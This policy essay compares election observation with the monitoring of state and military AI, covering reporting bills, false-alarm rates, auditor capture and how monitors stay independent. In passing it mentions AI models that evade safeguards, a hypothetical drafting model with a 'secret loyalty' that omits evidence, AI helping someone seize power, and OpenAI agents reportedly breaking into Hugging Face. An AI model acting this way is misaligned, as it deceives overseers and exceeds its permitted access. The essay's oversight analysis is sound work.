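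A supplier may also be unable to tell whether its customer is keeping the contract. An earlier briefing by the Congressional Research Service (2026) noted that Anthropic reportedly had to ask the Pentagon about its models' part in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. If a company trains the model to refuse prohibited uses, the limit holds even where the company cannot see how the model is being used. The appeals court accepted this kind of enforcement as grounds for calling a supplier a risk.

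Few suppliers could afford to hold out as Anthropic did. Its Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million in total, while its revenue in May was running at more than $47 billion a year. A small company that sells only to the armed forces would probably sign.

### Reporting bills in Congress

A statute would bind the government whichever supplier it used. The Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft encourages the Pentagon to use more of this technology but adds requirements that an inspector could check. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system and stop it, and the system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would keep a repository of failures and near misses. The draft would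 also forbid autonomous systems from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft has the Pentagon's own testing office check that weapons work in realistic conditions, though the department wants to cut that office's budget by two-thirds. The draft's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in several other Democratic bills, which is a serious gap because surveillance was half of the dispute with Anthropic.

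The House passed its own version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026). In the Senate, a vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 on 14 July, short of the 60 votes needed (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). Leaders of both chambers then negotiated a joint text, which they had still not released in early December. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported that they might release it within days and described new controls on chip exports in the package. It was not yet public whether the rules on autonomous weapons had survived.

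A separate bill deals with reporting. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, introduced S. 5601 on 29 September. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), it would apply to companies with Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million that have spent at least $1 billion on AI research over three years, or that use a model from a company that has. It sets several deadlines:

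- A company must tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that poses an acute risk to national security.
- The defense secretary must inform the armed services committees within seven days of receiving such a notice.
- A company must report a material vulnerability or worrying behaviour in a model within seven days of finding that it is material, as Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, adds.
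- At least every 90 days, a company must certify that what it has told the Pentagon is still accurate.

An urgent warning could therefore take ten days to reach Congress, which is slow for an emergency but much faster than an audit. The recertification is also useful because it puts review of a permanent capability on something like a schedule.

But these are reports by suppliers, mostly about their own security. A company would have to report that a spy had stolen its model or that the model had evaded its safeguards. As Vincent and The Vanguard USA describe the bill, the company would have no duty to report that an agency had used the model to rank protesters, and it might never learn of such use on a closed network.

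The notification system grew out of Gillibrand's Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, which she introduced in June. Her 2 June bill, apparently the same one, would ban using AI to target nuclear weapons. The Senate committee left that ban out of its draft.

### Why an observer's report has consequences

Ukraine's 2004 presidential election shows how much can follow from a timely finding. The day after the run-off on 21 November, international observers, including ODIHR, announced that it had fallen well short of Ukraine's commitments. Large crowds were already protesting in Kyiv, and the United States and the European Union refused to accept the official result. The losing candidate, Viktor Yushchenko, went to the Supreme Court, which annulled the run-off on 3 December. He won the repeat vote on 26 December.

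The observers did not achieve this alone. Ukrainian groups had also found fraud, exit polls contradicted the count, and the judges heard evidence from the candidates' lawyers. But the observers published their statement while protesters, foreign governments and judges were still deciding what to do, and it would have had much less effect if they had published it in March.

Reporting quickly increases the risk of error. After Kenya's presidential election of August 2017, several international missions gave broadly favourable early verdicts on the voting. Three weeks later the Supreme Court annulled the election, largely because of failures in transmitting the results, a stage that came after the polling most observers had watched. Observers can correct a preliminary statement in the final report, but by then most of their audience has stopped paying attention.

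### Who could act on a finding about AI

A finding about state AI would normally reach people who had no pending decision to make. They would also have different powers and different access to the evidence.

| Recipient | What it can do | What it can see | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Vote, protest, boycott a supplier | Whatever the monitor may publish | It cannot check secret evidence |
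| The legislature | Cut funds, change the law, summon witnesses | Classified findings, at least in some committees | The majority may not want to embarrass the government |
| The courts | Stop a practice, order an agency to delete data | Secret evidence, if a judge agrees to read it in private | Somebody with a right to sue must bring a case |

The public can react quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store the day after Trump's order, and some users reportedly deleted ChatGPT because OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon. These choices rewarded one company and punished another, but they did not affect the Pentagon. Citizens can punish a government at the next election, but that may be years away and will be decided mostly on other issues.

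Legislators have stronger powers, but usually only the majority can use them. FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* (2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House for a closed-door briefing by 11 November on contracts, record-keeping and past incidents involving AI chatbots. As examples of AI misuse, they cited an American strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children, and a near miss in which the navy prepared to intercept a misidentified ship. But they also wrote that if the military had killed the children on a chatbot's faulty advice, Americans had a right to know. Even senior members of the committees concerned could not establish what part AI had played.

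As members of the minority, Raskin and Garcia could ask for information but not compel anyone to provide it. That will change in January 2027, when the Democrats take over both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools among the subjects that Democrats and outside groups want to investigate. A finding that had no effect in October could therefore lead to a subpoena in February, without any new evidence. The information still won't be easy to get. Congress's best alternative to asking the Pentagon is to ask its suppliers, but Trump has told federal contractors to notify the White House of requests from Congress and to work with the White House on them, according to a notice in Defense Daily's *AI-Focused Defense Firms Increase Lobbying Expenditures by More Than 60 Percent* (2026).

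Courts can provide the strongest remedy, but someone must first show that the government has harmed them. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs, who included Amnesty International, could not prove that the government had intercepted their messages under a secret programme. A few months later Edward Snowden leaked a court order requiring Verizon to hand over customers' phone records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could sue over the phone records programme, which an appeals court ruled unlawful in 2015.

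A monitor could lawfully supply that missing proof. If it found that a police system had wrongly flagged 4,000 people, it could ask for a legal requirement to notify them, and any of them could then go to court. This would work for policing and some surveillance. It would help very little with an air strike abroad, because the victims rarely have access to the attacker's courts, or with a secret loyalty that has not yet harmed anybody.

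### Reports to Congress drafted by AI

The number of reports the Pentagon owes Congress grew from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, according to GAO figures that Rogelberg cites. Michael has said that he loads the relevant papers into an AI model, which helps produce in five hours a report that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Another official, Jacob Glassman, said that a short-staffed team had used GenAI.mil for a report to Congress and told him it was their best in five years.

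If 1,400 reports took 200 hours each, the total would be 280,000 hours a year, or the work of about 160 people. At five hours each, it would be 7,000 hours, or the work of four people. Michael's example is probably not typical, but savings near that size could let the Pentagon report more often and in more detail.

Drafting with a model is risky because some of those 200 hours went into finding things out. An official who has to write a page about a system's failures may phone the unit that uses it and hear of one that nobody has written down. A model that works from "all the papers" can report only what they contain. It can also produce fluent text about a safeguard that exists only in a plan, and a tired reader in Congress may not notice. When the subject is AI, the department would be using one AI system to describe how others are controlled. If that system had a secret loyalty, it could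 leave out evidence of similar loyalties in the others.

Election observers avoid this problem because they write their own reports and the host's account is only one of their sources. Congress could get some of the same protection by asking for the underlying records with each report and requiring a named official to certify the facts. It could also have its own staff or GAO trace a random sample of statements back to their sources. Checking ten statements from each report might be enough to discourage carelessness.

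### How many alarms would be true

Before reporting a suspected abuse to anyone, a monitor should work out how likely the suspicion is to be correct. Suppose a government has 300 AI systems and misuses 0.5 per cent of them, or 1.5 on average. The monitor's check catches 80 per cent of misused systems and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misused | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
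| Not misused | 14.9 | 283.6 | 298.5 |
| Total | 16.1 | 283.9 | 300 |

Of 16.1 flags, 1.2 are correct. The chance that a flagged system is really misused is therefore about 7 per cent, although the check itself sounds fairly accurate. In general,

P(misused if flagged) = *p* × *s* / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

where *p* is the share of systems that the government misuses, *s* is the share of those that the check catches, and *f* is the share of the others that it wrongly flags. The result is low because abuse is rare. If the government misused 10 per cent of its systems, the same check would be right about 64 per cent of the time.

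If a monitor published every flag and named the system, it would falsely accuse about 12 programmes for each one it accused correctly. Officials would soon cite the false alarms to dismiss a true one. The accusations could also reveal secret programmes to foreign rivals for no benefit.

Publishing only the number of flags would be safer, but the public would learn almost nothing from it. The check would produce 15 flags on average even with no misuse, and chance would often move the number up or down by four. Sixteen flags would therefore be unsurprising whether a government misused one or two systems or none.

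Election observers have an easier task than AI monitors because they mostly judge patterns. If an observer wrongly gives one of 1,431 polling stations a bad rating, the national percentage barely changes, and nobody needs to know which station it was. An AI monitor is often looking for the one system that matters, so it cannot rely on its errors averaging out.

The remedy is to check again before publishing. If the monitor rechecks only the flagged systems, with the same error rates, about 56 per cent of those that fail both checks are really misused. Among those that also fail a third, the share is about 95 per cent. But only 0.8³, or 51 per cent, of the misused systems would fail all three checks. These figures hold only if the checks make independent mistakes. If they all rely on the same faulty log, the second and third add little. It would be better to follow an automated flag with a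 different kind of check, such as interviews with the operators or a comparison with the army's stock of missiles.

Waiting for certainty can be dangerous too, especially when the suspected system might help someone seize power. How sure a monitor must be depends on the action it wants taken. If there is a 7 per cent chance that the suspicion is correct, a measure is worth taking when the harm it would prevent is more than about 12 times the harm it would do to an innocent programme. An order to preserve the logs and freeze updates for a week does little harm and easily passes that test, but a public accusation usually does not.

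So a monitor should issue its warnings in stages. It could first report a flag in confidence to the agency's inspector and a legislative committee, and set a deadline for the agency to explain it. It could publish the finding once a different kind of check had confirmed it. S. 5601 has a similar sequence for suppliers' warnings, but without a final, public stage. That stage matters because a confidential warning may go to the people responsible for the abuse. The monitor should therefore not extend the deadline if the agency fails to reply.

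### Reporting habits worth copying

Some of election observers' reporting practices would suit state AI with little change, such as publishing on a fixed date. A monitor has no polling day, but it can announce that its report will appear every May, whether or not the agencies have answered its questions. It can also choose the month for its effect. The Senate committee finished its defence bill in June this year, so a report in May would reach legislators just before they decided about money and rules, which is as close as the American calendar comes to the pressure of an election week.

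Dates also make promises easier to check. The AI companies that signed a White House accord in September have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Reporters can ask each company for its auditor's name on 1 January 2027. The White House announced these milestones for the companies, and the announcement included none for the government's own use of AI.

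Observers also state their methods. ODIHR publishes a handbook and reports how many polling stations its people visited. A monitor of AI could likewise publish how it chose the systems it examined, which rule it applied to each, and how often its checks go wrong. Without that error rate, readers could not calculate that 16 flags probably include one abuse. The monitor should not publish its test questions in advance, because an agency could train a model to answer them. It could publish a hash of the questions before the test and, if they are not secret, the questions themselves afterwards, to prove that it had not changed them to suit the result.

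A monitor of state AI would have to describe the limits of its access more carefully than an election mission does. An election mission can name the provinces it could not reach, but a monitor with security clearance may be unable to name a programme it did not see, or even to confirm that the programme exists. It could still report, for example, that it had examined 40 of 300 listed systems, had seen none in one branch of the armed forces, and drew no conclusion about the other 260. Officials would then find it harder to cite the report as a general endorsement of the state's conduct.

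Publicly reporting a refusal is the election-observation practice that transfers best to monitoring state AI, because the monitor can do it without access. In August 2021 ODIHR announced that it would not observe Russia's parliamentary election because the authorities would admit only 60 observers in total. A refusal to open military AI to a monitor does not prove abuse, but a dated list of refused requests would show a legislature where to use its own powers. If an agency had refused the monitor access to three systems, the committee that funds them could withhold next year's money until someone with a security clearance had inspected them.

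## How monitors lose their independence

A monitor can publish an agency's refusal to let it in. Once it is inside, the government may try to win it over, because a friendly monitor is more useful to a government than no monitor.

A monitor is captured when it loses its independence to those it monitors. This can happen when the government chooses or pays the monitor's staff, or when the monitor softens its findings to make sure it is allowed another visit. Independence is also at risk when the few people who understand a subject mostly work for the organisations they would have to judge. A government can also leave the real monitor alone and back a friendly body that looks like a monitor.

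### Observers who praise flawed elections

Ten monitoring organisations followed Azerbaijan's parliamentary election of February 2020. ODIHR concluded in its 42-page final report that the law and the political climate had prevented genuine competition. In a ten-page document, the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, called the same election competitive, open and free.

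Sunn Bush, Cottiero and Prather (2024) use this case in *Zombies Ahead* to introduce low-quality monitors, which are neither willing nor able to report fraud. They collected data on 1,067 national elections from 2000 to 2020, excluding long-established rich democracies, and identified 141 observer organisations. Because there was no full list of low-quality monitors, they used two separate measures of quality. An organisation was low-quality under the first measure if it had not endorsed the Declaration of Principles, and under the second if more than half of its final reports were missing or shorter than three pages. Reports by high-quality monitors averaged 43 pages.

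Their totals imply this overlap:

| | Usually publishes a full report | Seldom does | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed the Declaration | 20 | 14 | 34 |
| Did not endorse it | 8 | 99 | 107 |
| Total | 28 | 113 | 141 |

An endorsement is weak evidence of quality, since 14 of the 34 endorsers seldom published a substantial report. Both codings also measure habits rather than accuracy, so an organisation that praised every rigged election in a 43-page report would still pass the reporting test.

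Under the first coding, low-quality monitors attended about 23 per cent of elections in 2000 and 39 per cent in 2020. Ties to Russia predicted their presence most consistently. With other factors held at their averages, a country that exported nothing to Russia had a 42 per cent chance of hosting such a monitor, and one that sent a quarter of its exports there had a 60 per cent chance. Members of regional organisations made up mostly of autocracies were also more likely to host one, though this link was less reliable. A country's level of democracy was a surprisingly weak predictor. These are correlations, and trade with Russia may partly be a proxy for a shared history.

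Friendly observers can help a government even if they convince few people. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite research finding that protests after flawed elections are less likely when observers disagree than when they all criticise the vote. In Tunisia, Arab League observers raised an election's credibility more than better-qualified observers from the European Union and the United States did, perhaps because Tunisians trusted the Arab League's observers more.

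The International Association of Independent Political and Electoral Experts (IAPEE), founded in Moscow in April 2026, could make such missions easier to organise. Russian Election Monitor's *Kremlin’s new fake electoral observation ecosystem* (2026) reports that Russia's presidential administration, foreign ministry and election commission backed it, and that its charter was not public. Its president is an ambassador-at-large for Abkhazia, a breakaway region of Georgia, and has joined "observation missions" in occupied parts of Ukraine.

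Russian Election Monitor campaigns against such missions, but the Russian government openly supports them. TASS's *Moscow, like-minded partners advocate for impartial election criteria* reports that Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov hoped for "an alternative institution for assessing elections in a multipolar world". The head of Russia's election commission soon invited the association to observe the 2026 parliamentary election, according to the European Platform for Democratic Elections (EPDE, 2026), which supports citizen observers. EPDE's *Putin’s Party to Institutionalize Fake Election Observation Ahead of 2026 Duma ”Elections”* (2026) reports that the ruling party had already announced its own network. ODIHR expressed particular concern at the absence of international observation in Russia.

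Friendly missions also borrow the reputation of real institutions. EPDE's *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* (2026) identifies 29 current or former election officials who took part in biased missions between March 2024 and October 2025. The chair of South Africa's electoral commission, for example, praised the openness of the 2025 election in Belarus, which Alexander Lukashenko won with more than 87 per cent of the vote while the country held over 1,200 political prisoners. EPDE looks for conflicts of interest, conclusions the visit could not support, and secrecy about who paid, who issued the invitation and what the visitors reported.

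### What a friendly AI auditor would look like

The same three signs would help identify a friendly AI auditor. In the White House accord of 29 September 2026, six companies promised to have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check their safety controls. The accord covers the companies' models, not the government's use of them, but it is the nearest thing to a trial of such auditors.

The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the one-page text sets no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence and no duty to publish. The text also gives the government no part in choosing auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. She is right about the text, though her firm sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules.

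Two of the companies have since announced terms. Anthropic published *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) on 15 October, and OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) details the OpenAI agreements. Mother Jones is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

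| Assessor | Company | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments |
| METR | OpenAI | "Agreed access", for a narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Four months inside the company, which selects the staff it may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty |
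| Transluce | OpenAI | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved beforehand |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | "Deep access" to models and systems, without a definition |

In many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. It presents the agreements as fulfilling the accord, which is easy to fulfil because it sets no minimum. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds OpenAI's claim plausible but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised in September.

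Goodfire has an additional conflict of interest because its work includes helping to correct the models' behaviour. Desai says that any auditor who helped design the controls has a reason to judge them favourably.

None of these organisations is the AI equivalent of IAPEE. They have technical skill, and METR staff helped write a critical report on OpenAI after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But the accord would also allow a much weaker auditor. Besides hiring auditors by the end of December, the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, CNA reports. Nothing requires the committees to publish what they read.

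A government could use the same loose terms for its own AI. For example, a defence ministry could hire a consultancy, show it ten well-run systems for a week, and announce that independent experts found effective controls. The announcement might be true, but the ministry would have chosen the experts, the systems they saw and the wording the public read.

Monitors usually protect their independence by publishing their methods, so that readers can compare ten pages of praise with 42 pages of evidence. This works less well when the evidence is secret, though a monitor can still describe its sample. The White House has been unwilling to disclose even that much about its voluntary process for vetting new models. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the White House would share the framework only with selected companies, so outsiders could not tell whether a model had passed a hard test or an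 easy one.

Under paragraph 11 of the Declaration, an organisation should not send a mission if its presence is likely to lend legitimacy to a clearly undemocratic election. If it does send one, it should say publicly that its presence implies no approval. An AI monitor could adopt this rule without anyone's consent. But a government can replace a monitor who refuses with one who accepts, so refusal works best when the respected monitors agree on minimum terms in advance, as the endorsers of the Declaration did, and say publicly which term the government rejected.

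### Who pays the monitor

Paragraph 6 of the Declaration, in the ACE Project's text, excludes observers with political or economic conflicts of interest. Missions should also refuse "funding or infrastructural support" from the government whose election they observe, and be ready to disclose who pays them.

ODIHR doesn't strictly follow this rule, but it largely achieves its purpose. Its core budget comes from all the OSCE states, including the ones it observes, while other governments send and pay for most of its observers. A host therefore cannot cut off a mission's funding by itself, but a large contributor can put pressure on the whole organisation, as the United States did when it demanded budget cuts.

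A domestic monitor of state AI cannot refuse government money, because its budget comes from the same treasury as the army's. It can still be safer if the legislature sets its budget and the agencies it examines have no say. In 2025 a US House committee proposed cutting the Government Accountability Office's budget by almost half, but Congress kept it at about $812 million. The protection a legislature offers therefore depends on its majority, and a budget fixed for several years would be harder to use as a threat.

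The best evidence on auditors' pay comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories were required to have their pollution audited and each chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists randomly selected a group of factories and had auditors assigned to them by lottery. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Auditors under the old system tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The randomly assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories they audited polluted less.

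The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of the money. It is also easier to recheck a chimney's emissions than to repeat an audit of a secret model. Still, the arrangement would suit the AI industry, where auditors now negotiate their terms with the companies they assess. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay evaluators, most of which are non-profits. METR said in 2025 that it took no payment from AI companies for evaluations, though it had accepted free model access and computing credits. An election mission that strictly followed paragraph 6 would have to refuse equivalent support from a host government.

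A levy could solve part of the problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget through fees on the plants it regulates, which must also give its resident inspectors free offices. This does little harm because a plant cannot choose its inspector, bargain over the fee or withhold it after a bad report. A similar levy on suppliers of military AI could pay for audits, as long as a public body assigned the auditors. Some states are moving towards public control of who may audit. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors.

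### The clearance as a veto

The Declaration bars hosts from interfering in the choice of observers and requires them to accredit everyone a mission selects who meets clear, reasonable and non-discriminatory requirements. These rules are meant to stop a government from accepting a mission of 60 while rejecting the three people who know the country best.

Governments regain the power to decide who monitors them when monitors need security clearances. Officials investigate a candidate's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, with good reason, because a spy on the monitor's staff would do serious damage. But an official can also use the process to exclude a critic, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish that from a legitimate refusal. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and that an ordinary employment board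 could not review the merits of a refusal.

Even a limited veto over appointments can change a monitor a great deal. Suppose 20 people are qualified to sit on a panel of five, but only ten are firm enough to publish a damaging finding despite pressure. If a lottery picks the panel, there is an even chance that firm members will have a majority and less than a 2 per cent chance that the panel will have none. If the government first rejects eight of the ten firm candidates, a firm majority becomes impossible and the chance of having none rises to 32 per cent. This can happen even if all five members are honest, well qualified and owe the government no favours.

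The government keeps its veto after appointment, because it can withdraw a clearance. In March 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Mark Zaid, a lawyer known for representing whistleblowers. A federal judge blocked the revocation that December with a preliminary order. A monitor's technical experts would need similar protection, such as written reasons for any refusal, a deadline, and an appeal to a judge who can read the file. The monitor could also publish how many of its candidates the government had rejected, which would leave the veto in place but make a pattern of rejections visible.

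Appointing a monitor's leaders requires a different safeguard. Paragraph 13 of the Declaration lets a mission insist that all the main political competitors accept its presence. A legislature could similarly require a two-thirds vote to appoint the head of an AI monitor, so that the governing party could not usually fill the post alone. In Britain, the prime minister nominates the members of the parliamentary committee that oversees the intelligence services. In 2020, the government expected the committee to elect Chris Grayling, a former Conservative minister, as its chair. Julian Lewis, another Conservative, won with opposition votes instead, and the party expelled him from its parliamentary group the same day. The committee published its delayed report on Russian interference the following week.

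### The American removals of 2025

A government that cannot control who is appointed as a monitor may still be able to dismiss monitors. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reviews American counterterrorism programmes, including surveillance, and by law no more than three of its five members may belong to one party. In January 2025 Trump removed its three Democratic members. One seat was already vacant, so the board had one member left, fewer than the three it needs to make formal decisions.

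Two of the three removed members, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued. In May a federal judge ruled their removal unlawful, reasoning that the board could not do its job if the president could dismiss members at will. An appeals court suspended that ruling in July. Felten is a computer scientist, so the board lost a member unusually well equipped to question an agency about its algorithms.

Also in January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, including the Pentagon's. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September a judge ruled that the dismissals were illegal but refused to reinstate anyone, because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again a month later. None of the plaintiffs in either case was back in office at the end of 2025.

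Six-year terms did not protect the privacy board's members, and the statute never explicitly required the president to have a reason for removing them. The inspectors general had clearer procedural protection, but violating it had little practical consequence. An AI monitor that sent its first, confidential warnings to an agency's inspector general would therefore depend on an official the president may already have replaced.

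GAO is harder to capture in this way because it belongs to the legislature. Its head serves a single 15-year term, with no chance of reappointment, and only Congress can remove him or her. ODIHR is protected differently, because no host government acting alone can dismiss its director. A domestic AI monitor inside the executive would have neither protection, even if its statute called it independent.

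### Access that the host can take away

An observer who criticises an election may not be invited to the next one. ODIHR can accept that risk because it has dozens of other countries to observe, and a government that refuses to invite it attracts attention. A monitor that covers only one country's military AI has no work if it loses access, and its staff know this when they decide how to phrase a finding.

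*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) makes a version of this argument about evaluators in companies. Gyges writes that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. That is true of the voluntary arrangement, but his conclusion that METR is no check at all goes too far. Anthropic would have to explain why it suddenly ended a programme it had announced with some pride, and METR could describe how it ended. An intelligence agency that ended a secret arrangement would face much less embarrassment.

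Access also depends on people being willing to talk. At elections, the Declaration protects them from reprisals. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC. Two of them said they believed the reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees could be afraid to talk to evaluators unless they have a written list of what they may say. Such a list would matter even more in a classified programme, where an employee who guessed wrong could go to prison.

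The nuclear regulator's resident inspectors have stronger access. They work at the plant every day under federal law, and the operator may not warn its staff that an inspector is coming. A resident inspector can therefore write a harsh report and still return to the plant the next day.

### Too few people who understand the systems

An election observation mission needs some specialists, but it can train most short-term observers in a few days. Very few people can examine the internals of an advanced AI model. Stanford University's *AI Index* reported that about 71 per cent of new doctoral graduates in AI in the United States and Canada took jobs in industry in 2022, up from about 41 per cent in 2011. A monitor has to recruit from people whose former colleagues work at AI companies and whose best future job offers will probably come from those companies.

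In a passage that Gyges quotes, METR discloses that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have also been attacked for their links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Different critics may therefore see the same evaluator as too close to the companies or too hostile to AI.

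Developers and the armed forces are also exchanging people. In 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including senior figures from Meta, OpenAI and Palantir, lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it. Each exchange may be useful, but an engineer who wants a career in military AI would offend a growing share of potential employers by writing a critical audit.

The shortage also limits how much a monitor can do. METR's part in the Hugging Face investigation involved two of its staff and a researcher from another non-profit. According to Mother Jones, they had six days on site in all and so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. A monitor that borrows such agents from the company or agency it is investigating also depends on its subject for analysis.

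The nuclear regulator normally limits resident inspectors to seven years at one site so that they don't grow too close to the plant. It also bars inspectors from owning shares in nuclear companies. Rotation works because dozens of American plants use broadly similar reactors, so most of what an inspector learns at one plant applies at the next. An AI monitor could rotate staff between the army, the police and the intelligence services, but each move might require new clearances and months of study.

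Seven years would also be far too long for AI, where an evaluator might see several generations of models in two years. But a shorter limit would worsen the shortage of experts. A monitor that needs 12 experts at a time, each serving for two years before a four-year break, needs a pool of 36. Rotation between sites also doesn't remove an inspector's incentive to please a future employer. For that, the monitor would need to pay competitive salaries and bar staff, for a year or two, from joining any agency or supplier they had examined. Some good candidates would refuse those terms, which is a reason to train more people before writing strict rules.

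### Several monitors at once

Several missions often observe the same election. Sunn Bush and colleagues cite Hyde's finding that competition among high-quality observers improved their methods in a "race to the top". Several monitors are also harder to capture than one. If a government had an independent 30 per cent chance of capturing each of three monitors, it would have a 2.7 per cent chance of capturing all three.

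Monitors of secret AI would not be independent of one another. If one security office clears the staff of all three monitors and one agency decides what they see, a single decision can weaken them all. Separate terms of access create another problem. OpenAI's four assessors have different access, so each may report accurately on its own part while nobody sees the whole, and the company can quote the most favorable report.

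Competition can lower standards too, if the monitored body chooses its monitor. The Gujarat auditors competed for factories' business partly by offering favourable readings. Having several AI monitors would be a safeguard if each answered to a different body, for example one to the legislature, one to the courts and one to a group of allied states. They should also be able to compare findings. Disagreement between them would then be informative, whereas disagreement between an honest monitor and one that favours the government mostly helps the government.

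### Opponents at the count

The defences so far try to find people without a stake in the result. Paragraph 14 of the Declaration instead calls for hosts to let parties and candidates watch every stage of an election because they have "vested interests" in it. In Kenya, party agents watch officials count the ballots at each polling station and sign the form that records the result. The count is credible because agents from rival parties, each eager to catch the other side's mistakes, have signed the same form.

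Capture is less of a threat when the monitors are the government's rivals, because the government would have to win them over. Opposition legislators are the obvious candidates to monitor state AI, especially when the danger is a coup. They would be among the first targets of an AI system that served the president personally, so they have a strong reason to look for one.

Legislators who rely on secret briefings lack most of what makes a party agent effective. An agent sees the ballots, understands what counts as a vote and can photograph the form. A legislator sees what officials choose to present and, like Senator Rockefeller in 2003, may have no expert to consult. Parties also need thousands of agents to cover an election, but only a handful of legislators have the access and the time.

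Parties don't always disagree about the powers of the state, either. In May 2011 Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall warned that Americans would be angry to learn how their government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, the law behind the bulk collection of phone records. They could not say what the interpretation was, and few people took notice until Edward Snowden's leak two years later. Both senators were Democrats, like the president, while the opposition party's leaders mostly supported the programme. A party that expects to win the next election may prefer to inherit a powerful system rather than restrict it.

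Opposition members also need rights that do not depend on the majority. A 1928 American law lets any seven members of the House's main oversight committee request information from federal agencies without the majority's support, but courts have never settled whether members can enforce it. Under Germany's constitution, a quarter of the members of parliament can force an inquiry, although the government can still withhold some secrets from it, as it did with the search terms that American intelligence had given to German intelligence.

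A legislature could give the opposition a role closer to that of a party agent at a vote count. Opposition members of the intelligence or defence committee could pick a few AI systems each year for inspection, without the majority's agreement, and send cleared engineers of their choice to watch the monitor's tests. The engineers would not run the systems themselves. Afterwards, each party's representatives would sign a short public statement that they had seen what they asked to see, or refuse to. A refusal would reveal no secret, but it would carry more weight than the senators' warning in 2011 because the public would expect a signature and notice that it was missing.

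Opponents have reasons to exaggerate, and a party could refuse every year to get headlines. Election observers treat a party's complaint as information to check. An independent monitor could do the same with a refusal and publish whether the tests supported it. Party representatives therefore complement a neutral monitor but cannot replace one. They would still have a reason to look closely if the government had captured the monitor.
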